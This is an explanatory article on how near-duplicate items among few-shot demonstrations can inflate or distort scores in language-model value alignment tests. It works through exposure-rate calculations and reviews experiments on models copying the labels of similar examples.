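# Near-duplicate leakage in few-shot evaluations of value alignment

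## How value alignment is tested with examples in the prompt

Aligning a language model with a person's or group's values means getting it to answer as they would, or in a way they would approve of. Developers mostly do this by training the model further. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in-context alignment, which leaves the model unchanged and puts the values in its prompt as instructions, worked examples or both. Researchers then ask the model test questions and count how often its answers match those of the person or group.

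Near-duplicate leakage can distort a value alignment test when the prompt contains worked examples. Researchers often draw the examples and the test questions from the same dataset, and a dataset of moral stories or survey questions may well contain closely related items, such as one story in two wordings. If the prompt shows the answer to one of these items and the test asks about another, the model can score well by repeating the answer it has just seen, even if it has learned nothing about the values being tested.

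### In-context learning and the choice of examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and set out the usual terms. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction and the question. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or only recognizes a pattern from training.

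A demonstration is a labelled example in the prompt, a probe is the test item that the model must answer, and the demonstration pool is the set of labelled items from which the demonstrations come. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a notation in which the model draws its answer from p(y | d₁, …, d_K, x), where x is the probe and each demonstration dᵢ is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an item and its label. Leakage depends on how close some xᵢ is to x and how much its label yᵢ reveals about the answer to x.

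The simplest way to choose the K demonstrations is to draw them at random, but the score then depends heavily on the draw. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), five random draws for a sentiment test gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. Using the same set for every probe makes the test repeatable. The paper proposed a third method, similarity retrieval. A second, smaller model (an encoder) turns the probe and every item in the pool into vectors, and the items whose vectors are closest to the probe's go into the prompt. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 scored 46% with the ten closest items and 31% with the ten farthest.

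They also tested a baseline without GPT-3, in which the answer was decided by a vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels. This is close to lookup, which means answering with the label of the most similar demonstration. On film reviews the vote did no better than chance (50.2%), while GPT-3 reached 92.0% with neighbours from the same encoder. So a close example can help even when its label doesn't give the answer. But with an encoder already trained on the pool's labels, the vote alone reached 92.5% and GPT-3 only 93.4%. The scope for lookup therefore depends on the pool and the encoder as well as the language model.

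Retrieval has since become common in work on values. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) ranked candidate demonstrations by their similarity to the probe, by how far the members of a group agree about an example, and by how sharply they separate good responses from bad ones. Because similarity still counts in that ranking, another version of the probe's story can rank high if the pool contains one.

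### Three common test formats

Many tests ask the model to predict a group's survey answers. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, turned questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results from many countries, into claims for the model to call true or false. An invented item in that style:

> Question: Should employers read their staff's work email? Claim: The majority of people from Norway would answer this question as "No". I think this claim is [True/False].

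The most common answer in the survey data fixes the label. The demonstrations are other questions with the same country's answers.

In another format the model chooses the response that best fits a value profile, meaning a list of numbers that records how much weight a person gives to each of several values. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built such a test from AskReddit questions and chatbot replies, with scores from 0 to 1 for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Here is an invented item with two of the six values:

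> My brother wants me to write him a job reference and sign it as his old manager. Should I?
> Response A: "Yes, help him out. He's family." (loyalty 1.00, fairness 0.17)
> Response B: "Offer to write one under your own name." (loyalty 0.50, fairness 0.83)

The model is not given those scores for the probe and has to estimate them. A simple program then picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile in Euclidean distance. For a profile of loyalty 1.00 and fairness 0.50, the distances are 0.33 for A and 0.60 for B, so the program picks A. For a profile of loyalty 0.50 and fairness 1.00, they are 0.97 and 0.17, so it picks B. Adams and colleagues gave the model the five most similar scenarios as demonstrations, with their scores filled in. A leaked label in this format would be a score for one value, which the program would then use to pick the response.

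The last format asks for a verdict on an act in a short story. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. The permitted answers vary. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) allows only "It's good," "It's wrong" and "It's acceptable". An invented item for it:

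> Lena promised to water her neighbour's plants. She went to the beach instead, and the plants died.

To test alignment with a particular group, the researcher takes the label from that group's verdicts.

### The alignment gain

The alignment gain, the usual measure of whether demonstrations worked, is the score with demonstrations minus the score without them on the same probes. Mahbub and colleagues report their results this way. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 63.9% zero-shot to 71.2% with demonstrations that carried the true survey labels, a gain of 7.3 points. On OpinionQA, which covers Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.0%, a gain of 11.5 points. The zero-shot prompt already names the country or party, so the gain measures only what the examples add.

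Demonstrations show the model the task and the expected form of an answer, provide information about the group, and sometimes reveal the answer to the probe. The difference between scores with and without demonstrations combines all these effects. Demonstrations can help even when there is no group to learn about. In *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark in which a model picks the right moral for a fable, a single demonstration raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 4.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a group's values, even without leakage.

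### Four kinds of sibling

A sibling of a probe is an item that comes from the same scenario, character, question or template. Suppose that the probe is this story, and that the model must predict whether a certain group would call the nurse's act right or wrong:

> Amira, a nurse on the night shift, finds that her colleague Tom has given a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient is unharmed, and Tom asks her to say nothing. Amira reports the error.

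Any of the following could turn up among the demonstrations, with the group's verdict attached.

| Kind of sibling | Demonstration | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded scenario | You are a nurse on nights. Tom, who works with you, has doubled a patient's painkiller by mistake. No harm came of it and he begs you to keep quiet. You report it. | Right |
| Same character, new episode | A month later Amira sees Tom taking a box of dressings home from the ward. She reports him. | Wrong |
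| Same template, names or stakes changed | Joel, a pharmacist, finds that his sister has filled a prescription at twice the correct dose. The customer is unharmed, and she asks him to say nothing. Joel reports the error. | Right |
| Second claim about the same question | Claim: Most of the group would call Amira's report of the overdose wrong. | False |

The reworded story nearly gives away the answer, because only the wording has changed. Researchers produce such pairs deliberately, to test whether a model's judgement stays the same. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents every scenario in a second-person and a third-person version, with the same facts in the same order. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting a dilemma in the first person, or for adding one irrelevant sentence about the weather or a cat. These collections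 work well for that purpose, but they create a risk of leakage when someone later pools all the versions and splits the pool at random.

A new episode with the same character is much less informative. In the table it is even misleading, because this group approves of reporting an overdose but disapproves of reporting petty theft. Items that share an opening can mislead in a similar way. For several categories of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of moral judgements, crowdworkers wrote one sentence and then several different follow-up sentences. Two such items overlap heavily in wording, but the label depends on the second sentence.

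The label of a template sibling is often good evidence for the test item's label, but occasionally bad evidence. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) took 302 moral dilemmas and added up to three variants of each, which spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the suffering more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. For most of the 22 models tested, a variant made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a survey of 132 people, the average shift was between 8 and 12 points. Shifts of that size will change some verdicts and leave many others the same. Each person in the survey saw only one version of any scenario, so that their answer to one version could not influence their answer to another.

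When a question's only possible answers are "right" and "wrong", a "False" label on one claim about it makes the other claim true. If one claim is an example in the prompt and the other is the probe, a model that copies the label will get the probe wrong, and a model that reverses it will get the probe right without knowing anything about the group. With three possible answers, a "True" label on one claim still makes the other two false, but a "False" label doesn't determine which of the other two is true. Mahbub and colleagues used questions with two or three answer options. To check consistency, they gave the model both claims about a two-option question separately and tested whether it called exactly one of them true.

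Some siblings pose a greater risk than others. A near-duplicate is an item, sibling or not, so close to the probe that its label is strong evidence of the probe's label. Exposure is the broader condition that the prompt contains a labelled sibling of the probe, whether or not the model uses it.

### Leakage depends on the claim

Whether exposure counts as leakage depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the score. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a different task, predicting what kind of move comes next in a dialogue (a request, say, or a confirmation). If the researcher claims that a system can handle dialogues it has never seen, its demonstrations may not include any label from the test dialogue. Earlier labels from that dialogue are fair evidence when the claim is that the system can follow a dialogue as it unfolds,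 provided the system would actually have access to them by that point. Earlier text without labels is not label leakage under either claim.

The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose an assistant is told that a user approved of Joel's report and has to predict what she will say about Amira's. If the claim is that the assistant can predict this user's next answer, it should use her verdict on Joel's report. Studies of individual survey respondents work this way. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers that members of a Dutch survey panel had provided before 2023 and asked them to predict the same people's later answers. On questions from the panel's recurring questionnaires, GPT 5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the respondent, 50.7% with 34 background facts such as age and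 income, and 53.1% with a summary of earlier answers and the most closely related ones in full. The improvement is small but fairly convincing, because the earlier answers came from one-off surveys on other topics and the model could not repeat what a person had said to the same question the year before.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a method that estimates a person's values from a few survey responses and adjusts the model's internal workings to match. On the World Values Survey, answers to eight questions produced 94% of the gain that the method got from a respondent's full history. Those eight answers are not leakage, because the method is meant to learn from them.

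Now suppose the researcher concludes that the model has learned how the user, or her whole profession, thinks about honesty at work, and will judge new situations accordingly. The prompt and the score are the same as before, but the verdict on Joel now counts as leakage. A model that only matched one overdose story to another would get the same score as one that had understood something about her values, and their scores would differ only on stories with no near-duplicate in the prompt. For this claim, generalization means answering correctly on probes that have no near-duplicate among the demonstrations, so a test must place each family of similar items entirely in the demonstrations or entirely in the probes.

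Leakage through the prompt differs from the better-known problem of test items appearing in a model's training data, which Brown and colleagues called data contamination. They studied it because GPT-3 had trained on a huge scrape of the web that could easily include published tests. They found little effect on most of their datasets, and for the few where scores looked inflated, they added an asterisk or left the result out. Contamination affects the model's weights, so it can raise both the zero-shot and few-shot scores, and subtracting one from the other to get the alignment gain may cancel part of the effect. A near-duplicate in the demonstrations affects only the few-shot score, so anything it adds is counted in full as alignment gain. Amini and colleagues make the related point that contamination cannot by itself explain why a model answers the same question differently when only the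 demonstrations change, though it may interact with them. Writing new test items after the model has finished training prevents contamination, but it does not prevent leakage through the prompt if the demonstrations come from the same batch.

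## Calculating how much copying could add to a score

Before running any model, a researcher can estimate how much copying could change a score. The estimate requires the share of probes that have a sibling in their prompt and how often a sibling's label matches the probe's.

### How often a sibling reaches the prompt

A hypothetical dataset has 200 scenarios with four variants each, for a total of 800 items. The researcher uses a row-level split, randomly dividing the items into five folds of 160 without regard to which are siblings. Each fold in turn supplies the probes, and the other 640 items form the demonstration pool. Every probe has three siblings somewhere in the dataset.

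Any one of those siblings is in the pool with probability 640/800 = 0.8. If it is there, a random draw of K demonstrations picks it with probability K/640. Multiplying the two gives K/800. The prompt therefore misses all three siblings with probability of about (1 − K/800)³, and the exposure rate e, the share of probes with at least one sibling in the prompt, is

e ≈ 1 − (1 − K/800)³

With 8 random demonstrations this is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 32 it is 1 − 0.96³, or 12%, and with 256 it is 1 − 0.68³, or 69%. The formula treats the three siblings as independent. Strictly they aren't, because a sibling that takes one of the K places leaves fewer for the other two, but an exact count changes these results by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

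Family size matters as much as the number of demonstrations. If the same 800 items came from 40 scenarios with 20 variants each, every probe would have 19 siblings, and 8 random demonstrations would expose 17% of the probes (1 − 0.99¹⁹).

Similarity retrieval raises exposure, because a sibling is usually among the items closest to the probe. If the retriever always ranks siblings first, a probe is unexposed only when all three of its siblings fall into its own fold. The probability of that is about 0.2³, so exposure reaches 99%. Amini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an earlier dialogue study, which cut conversations into overlapping windows and put a random 80% of the windows into training. The answer to a typical test window appears in five other windows, so the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

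Real retrievers don't always rank siblings first. Amini and colleagues retrieved four demonstrations per probe from pools that included earlier windows of the probe's own dialogue. A retriever based on word overlap found the immediately preceding window for 98%, 99% and 76% of probes in three dialogue collections. A neural encoder found it for 43%, 84% and 27%. Both retrievers did worst on the same collection, where one side of the dialogue used stock phrases and other dialogues looked almost as similar. The same could happen with a values dataset built from a few templates, because many other items would resemble the probe as closely as its true siblings do. The 99% is therefore an upper limit, and researchers who use retrieval have to count how many of their own probes were shown with a sibling.

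The exposure rate alone can sometimes rule out copying as the main explanation for a gain. Suppose a model gets 65% of the probes right zero-shot, and the researcher then uses 8 random demonstrations, which expose 3% of the probes. Even if the model now got every exposed probe right, its score would rise by only 3% of the remaining 35 points, or about 1 point. Most of an 8-point alignment gain would therefore need another cause.

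### Splitting the gain between exposed and unexposed probes

When exposure is common, the obvious next step is to score the exposed and unexposed probes separately. The overall alignment gain is the weighted average of the two:

alignment gain = e × (gain on exposed probes) + (1 − e) × (gain on unexposed probes)

Suppose that 60% of probes are exposed, and that demonstrations add 12 points on those and 2 points on the rest. The overall gain is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 points. These figures don't establish that 2 of those points came from learning about the group's values and the other 6 from copying.

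Researchers have long made this kind of comparison for training data. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that about 30% of the test questions in popular trivia-style datasets also appeared, sometimes reworded, in the training set. The best system correctly answered about half of one dataset's questions, but only about a third when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in the training set. An untrained program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer got about 20% right.

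The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the difference between the two groups. Copying could cause it, but the exposed probes could also have been easier to begin with. Popular trivia questions, for instance, may be both easier to answer and more likely to appear twice.

In the invented dataset this isn't a problem with random demonstrations, because every probe has three siblings and chance alone decides which probes are exposed. Real collections are less even, and might have ten variants of a simple story about a borrowed bicycle but only one version of a complicated custody dispute. The exposed probes would then be mostly bicycle stories. Subtracting the zero-shot score corrects for the model doing better on bicycle stories from the start, but not for the possibility that demonstrations help more with those stories even when none of them is a sibling. The bias can also run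 the other way, because a model that already gets 95% of the easy stories right has little room to improve on them.

Work on data contamination ran into the same difficulty. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on the questions that had no overlap with the training data. They warned that if the "clean" score was much higher, their filter might have removed the easier questions. On one dataset, the filter left only 6% of the examples, and they thought the lower score was more likely due to a difference in the kind of question than to memorization. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) argues more generally that comparing a full benchmark with its clean subset shows only a correlation.

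*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when the comparison fails. The researchers used pairs of models trained identically, except that one model in each pair had also seen some of the test questions. The other model's score on the same questions served as the true score. They then simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. When the contaminated questions were random, dropping them recovered the true score. When the contaminated questions were the hard ones, dropping them left an easier test and a biased estimate. To correct the bias, the researchers also had to estimate how the model would have answered the dropped questions if it had never seen them.

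### Running the same probes without their siblings

The way around this problem is to compare each probe with itself. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization of a training document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Because x is the same in both terms, its difficulty can't produce the difference. The measurement takes a lot of computation, though. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. They found little memorization of the hardest documents or of the easiest, which models predicted well whether or not they had seen them. Memorization was highest for documents in between, so the effect of exposure still varies with difficulty.

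Researchers with a single model trained on an example x can't observe how it would have performed on x without that training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats that performance as something researchers must estimate. Leakage through the prompt is much easier to study, because a researcher can give the model the same probe twice, once with its siblings in the prompt and once without, and observe both results.

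This leads to a definition of the lookup share, the part of the alignment gain that depends on siblings. Let S₀ be the zero-shot score, S₁ the score with the study's original prompts, and S₂ the score on the same probes after the researcher has replaced every sibling in the prompts with an item that isn't a sibling. Then

lookup share = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₀)

In the earlier example with an overall gain of 8 points, suppose that S₀ is 65% and S₁ is 73%. When the researcher removes the siblings, the gain on the exposed probes falls from 12 points to 7. The gain on the unexposed probes stays at 2 because their prompts haven't changed. S₂ is therefore 65 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 70%, and the lookup share is 3/8, or 38%. The comparison between exposed and unexposed probes gave 6/8, or 75%, which was too high because it relied on the assumption that demonstrations without siblings would help both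 groups equally.

The researcher should replace the siblings instead of deleting them, since a shorter prompt could lower the score for unrelated reasons. Removing duplicates from training data raises the same issue, because it shrinks the training set. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, removed near-duplicates from earlier researchers' collections of malware converted into images. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven benchmarks they retrained on. The smaller training sets might have explained the fall, so they enlarged a training set with more copies of its own images. Accuracy didn't improve, which pointed to the leaked test images as the cause.

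S₁ − S₂ includes everything a sibling contributes. Part of this is the label, but the text may also help, for example by drawing the model's attention to the relevant feature of the story. The full difference is the right amount to subtract for a claim about new situations. Showing that the model copies labels in particular would require keeping the sibling's text and changing only its label.

The share is also hard to interpret when the alignment gain is small, because its denominator is then close to zero. It can exceed 100% if the demonstrations lower the score once the siblings are removed, and it is negative if the siblings made a positive gain smaller. In these cases, the difference S₁ − S₂, in percentage points, is safer to report.

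### When the sibling's label is wrong

The examples so far have assumed that copying helps, which is true only if siblings tend to share a label. Let a be the share of exposed probes whose sibling has the same label. A model that always copies the sibling's label then has an accuracy of a on exposed probes.

Suppose again that the zero-shot score is 65% and that every probe has a sibling in its prompt, and suppose the model always copies the sibling's answer. If a = 0.8, copying raises the score to 80%, a gain of 15 points. If a = 0.65, the score doesn't change. If a = 0.2, the score falls to 20%, a loss of 45 points.

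Multiplying these changes by the exposure rates for the 800-item dataset gives the change in the overall score, in percentage points. The calculation assumes that the model copies a sibling whenever the prompt contains one and otherwise gives its zero-shot answer.

| Demonstrations | Exposure | a = 0.8 | a = 0.65 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random | 3% | +0.4 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 32 random | 12% | +1.7 | 0 | −5.2 |
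| 256 random | 69% | +10.3 | 0 | −30.9 |
| Nearest items, siblings always first | 99% | +14.9 | 0 | −44.6 |

The zeros are misleading because many individual answers change. Suppose there are 100 exposed probes with a = 0.65, and whether a sibling's label matches is independent of whether the model would have got the probe right zero-shot. If the model only copies, it gets wrong about 23 of the 65 probes it answered correctly zero-shot, and gets right about 23 of the 35 it answered incorrectly. Nearly half the answers switch between right and wrong, but the total is still 65%.

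The effect of copying is visible when probes are scored separately by whether the sibling's label matches. Copying raises accuracy from 65% to 100% where the label matches and lowers it from 65% to zero where it doesn't. The weighted average change is 0.65 × 35 − 0.35 × 65 = 0 points, so an unchanged overall score is no evidence that a test is free of leakage. Amini and colleagues set out this weighted sum for dialogue, where they observed a gain in one group and a loss in the other.

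*a* depends on how the variants were made, and it should be close to 1 when they only reword a story. Retrieval methods generally rely on similar items having the same label, and some strengthen that tendency on purpose. *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a method that moves the vector of each item in the pool towards the average for its label before looking for the nearest ones. More of the demonstrations then share the probe's label, and accuracy rises on several benchmarks. If the pool contains siblings, a method like this will tend to favour those whose labels match the probe's, which raises *a* and lets copying add more to the score.

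A small edit to a moral story can reverse how people judge it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 short scenarios and asked 374 people to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Cutting off an elder's beard had an average rating of −2.94 when it was done "to shame him" and 0.48 when it was done "to shave him". The average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs and was exactly zero in one more. If the sign of the rating is the label, copying the original's label would be right for 21 of the 30 new versions, so a is 0.7. That is only slightly higher than the 65% in the example, even though the paired stories are almost identical.

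The ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely changed between the two versions. They correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people, and none of the model's average ratings changed sign. The model had not seen the original's rating when it judged the new version, so a model can give siblings the same verdict without copying. This is another reason to define the lookup share by removing the siblings.

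Some datasets deliberately include similar items with opposite verdicts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend making small edits to test items that usually change the correct answer, so that a model can't succeed with a crude rule. They count a model as consistent only if it gets every item in such a set right. ETHICS includes similar sets in its questions about what people deserve, for which workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims in nearly the same words. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* gives credit only when a model classifies all four correctly. If each claim's prompt included the other three with their labels, only one of those labels would be correct for the claim being tested. Copying a label at random would therefore be right a third of the time, and would get all four claims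 right in 1 group out of 81, compared with 1 in 16 for flipping a coin.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured such a loss in a simple classifier that learned from training data instead of demonstrations. The classifier used a language model's internal activations to detect when a passage contradicted the model's memory. The data came in pairs, one version with the contradiction and one without. A row-level split separated many of the pairs, so a test item often had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. At one layer of the model, accuracy was 24% with this split, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 56% when Yen kept each pair together.

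A low value of a doesn't make a dataset safe, because a model can reverse the sibling's label, as with two claims about the same survey question. With two possible answers and a = 0.2, a model that always did this would score 80%. In the ETHICS groups, choosing whichever label is rarer among the other three claims gives the correct answer every time. A prompt that contains several complete pairs or groups might teach a model these rules, which would raise its score even though it had learned only how the dataset was built. The possible gain therefore depends on how well the sibling's label predicts the probe's, whether the two tend to match or differ. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which answers every probe with the label of the closest item in the pool, detects only direct copying.

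## Experiments on how models copy the labels of similar examples

A model that always repeated the label of a near-duplicate demonstration could gain or lose dozens of points, but real models copy only some of the time. Researchers have measured how often they do so on tasks such as judging product reviews, sorting questions by type and solving logic puzzles. None of these tasks involved values, so the results show how models can use a similar demonstration but don't measure how much copying occurs in value alignment tests.

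### The copying effect

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to repeat the label of any demonstration that closely resembles the probe. This was a problem for the paper's method, which made demonstrations without labelled data by finding sentences similar to the probe in ordinary text and attaching labels at random. In one example, the probe is a review complaining that a player isn't worth its price, and the prompt includes a similar complaint, "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "terrible" when that demonstration was labelled "terrible" and "great" when it was labelled "great".

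Their most direct test put the probe itself in the prompt as a demonstration, with either the right label or the wrong one. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, repeated the label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

The reviews had only two possible labels, so GPT-J's accuracy was 26.1% when an identical demonstration had the wrong label. With random, correctly labelled demonstrations, it scored 84.4% on the same dataset. An identical demonstration therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points when its label was right and lowered it by about 58 when its label was wrong. On these figures, if every prompt contained a copy of the probe, about 90% of the copies would need the right label for GPT-J to still score 84.4%.

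The percentages may not carry over to ordinary prompts. Lyu and colleagues used "channel" scoring, which compares how probable the review's text is after each label, whereas ordinary scoring compares how probable each label is after the text. A word-for-word copy of the review could affect the two methods differently. Both models are also old and small by current standards. Later work still supports the basic observation. Amini and colleagues saw a similar pull towards a neighbour's label when they let dialogue models retrieve demonstrations from the probe's own source.

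### Why random labels often do little harm

The copying effect seems to contradict a well-known result from the same year. Min and colleagues reported that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely lowers accuracy. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the model what the inputs look like and which answers are allowed.

Lyu and colleagues reproduced that result with random demonstrations but found that it did not hold for demonstrations similar to the probe. With random demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy over six datasets was 67.9% with correct labels and 67.4% with random ones. When the demonstrations were the probe's nearest neighbours from the training data, random labels reduced accuracy much more. This is because a random draw from a large, varied dataset rarely contains anything close to the probe, so each demonstration provides little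 information about the answer and a wrong label does little harm. A near-duplicate provides much more information, and the model is more likely to use its label.

The damage from random labels varied considerably between datasets. In another comparison, the researchers randomly labelled sentences from a large collection of general text. On customer reviews, GPT-J scored 77.8% with random sentences and 62.1% with the sentences nearest to the probe. On Amazon reviews the scores were almost the same, at 81.8% and 81.6%. With ordinary scoring, the average over six datasets was 59.4% for random sentences and 59.9% for the nearest ones. The nearest sentence in a general collection may not be very similar to the probe, which could explain why copying lowered scores so little in some of these tests.

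To reduce copying, Lyu and colleagues replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the original text, which was usually on a similar subject but less like the probe. They also labelled the demonstrations "good" or "bad" while asking the model to choose between "great" and "terrible", so that it couldn't answer by repeating a label. With both changes, accuracy on customer reviews rose from 62.1% to 80.1%, even though the labels were still random.

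Shuffling the labels of random demonstrations is a poor check for copying in a values test. If only 3% of probes have a near-duplicate in the prompt, the shuffle will barely affect the total score, even if the model copies the near-duplicate's label every time.

### Retrieval and label agreement

Similarity retrieval matters here because it deliberately puts close neighbours in the prompt. After Liu and colleagues' work on GPT-3, Rubin and colleagues trained a retriever to pick the demonstrations that most improved a model's answers. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that most methods still rank items by shared words or similar meaning. A reworded version of the probe would rank near the top on either measure.

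To measure how much retrieval helps, Chen and colleagues tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets, with eight demonstrations per probe. Choosing the nearest items as demonstrations instead of random ones raised average accuracy by 6.4 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B, the gain was largest on a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 91.0%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.4%.

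They also found that accuracy was higher when more of the demonstrations had the same label as the probe. This could be partly because some probes are easy. A review full of praise, for example, tends to have neighbours full of praise, and a model would probably label it correctly anyway. When the researchers changed their retrieval method so that more neighbours shared the probe's label, the effect on accuracy was modest. On the question-sorting task, the share of matching labels rose by more than 10%, but Llama 3's accuracy rose only from 91.0% to 92.6%.

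Comparing the model with simple voting gives a better idea of how much of its success could come from copying. For each probe, Chen and colleagues compared the most common label among the eight demonstrations with Llama 3's answer when given the same eight. They did this at several settings of their retrieval formula, ranging from using only the text, as ordinary retrieval does, to using only the labels. When the formula uses only the labels, every probe gets eight demonstrations with the same label, regardless of the probe's text.

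| Task | Nearest demonstrations: vote | Nearest demonstrations: Llama 3 | One label throughout: vote | One label throughout: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 87.3% | 96.0% | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 42.6% | 52.7% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| News topics | 91.7% | 93.5% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| Question types | 76.8% | 91.0% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

With the nearest demonstrations, Llama 3 beat the majority vote of their labels on every task, by 14 points on question types and 10 on the five-label reviews. It must have been doing more than repeating the majority label. On news topics it led by less than 2 points, so an evaluator looking only at the 93.5% score couldn't tell whether the model understood the topics or copied the labels of similar examples.

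When all eight demonstrations had the same label, Llama 3 did little or no better than the vote on three of the four tasks. It could evidently sort news stories, but it gave nearly all of them the label in the prompt.

### Demonstrations that all have the same label

Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied how models copy labels from demonstrations. The main task was to read a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answer "dog" or "cat". Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters received eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Their accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had a balanced mix of labels.

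For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, accuracy was 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. A single correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was the last demonstration before the probe, but made no difference when it was the first.

In a version with four animals, three models scored 78% to 92% with a balanced mix and 45% to 73% with random labels, so wrong labels aren't always as harmless as Min and colleagues found. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", accuracy on dogs was 1% for one model and about 45% for the other two, which shows that the models used the labels as a list of permitted answers.

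This copying differs from the kind Lyu and colleagues described because it doesn't depend on any one demonstration resembling the probe. But similarity retrieval could easily trigger it in a values test. Suppose the pool contains a dozen versions of a story about a broken promise, and the group disapproves of the act in all but one. A retriever given that one version as the probe may return eight others, all labelled "wrong". Both a close match and unanimous labels would then favour the incorrect answer.

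It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, because the six models had no training in following instructions. Ming Liu also tested two models that had this training, and both still failed on raw text prompts. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was prompted in its usual chat format, the gap between one-label and balanced prompts shrank to 18 points. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did better with a single label than with a balanced mix.

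### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when all their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say ...", and its label changed from positive to negative. They then put edited reviews among the 32 demonstrations and tested the models on unedited ones.

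With 32 original reviews in the prompt, Llama 2 7B got all or nearly all of the probes right. With 32 edited reviews, its accuracy was 56.9%, far below its zero-shot score of 96.4%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.9% to 66.0%. To check whether any odd demonstrations would lower accuracy this much, the researchers replaced the edited reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." Llama 2 7B then scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.1%, so most of the drop came from using reviews that looked normal but meant the opposite. A wordier edit, which looked less like the original, reduced accuracy less when only a few demonstrations were changed.

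The reverse test is closer to the problem of siblings with opposite labels. On edited reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% zero-shot but 48.0% with 32 original reviews as demonstrations. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 79.1% to 37.3%. A model that labelled each review by its resemblance to the demonstrations would make this kind of mistake, because the edited reviews contain the same praise as the originals. Qiu and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that the model infers from the prompt what sort of text to expect and which features matter, then applies those inferences to a different sort of probe.

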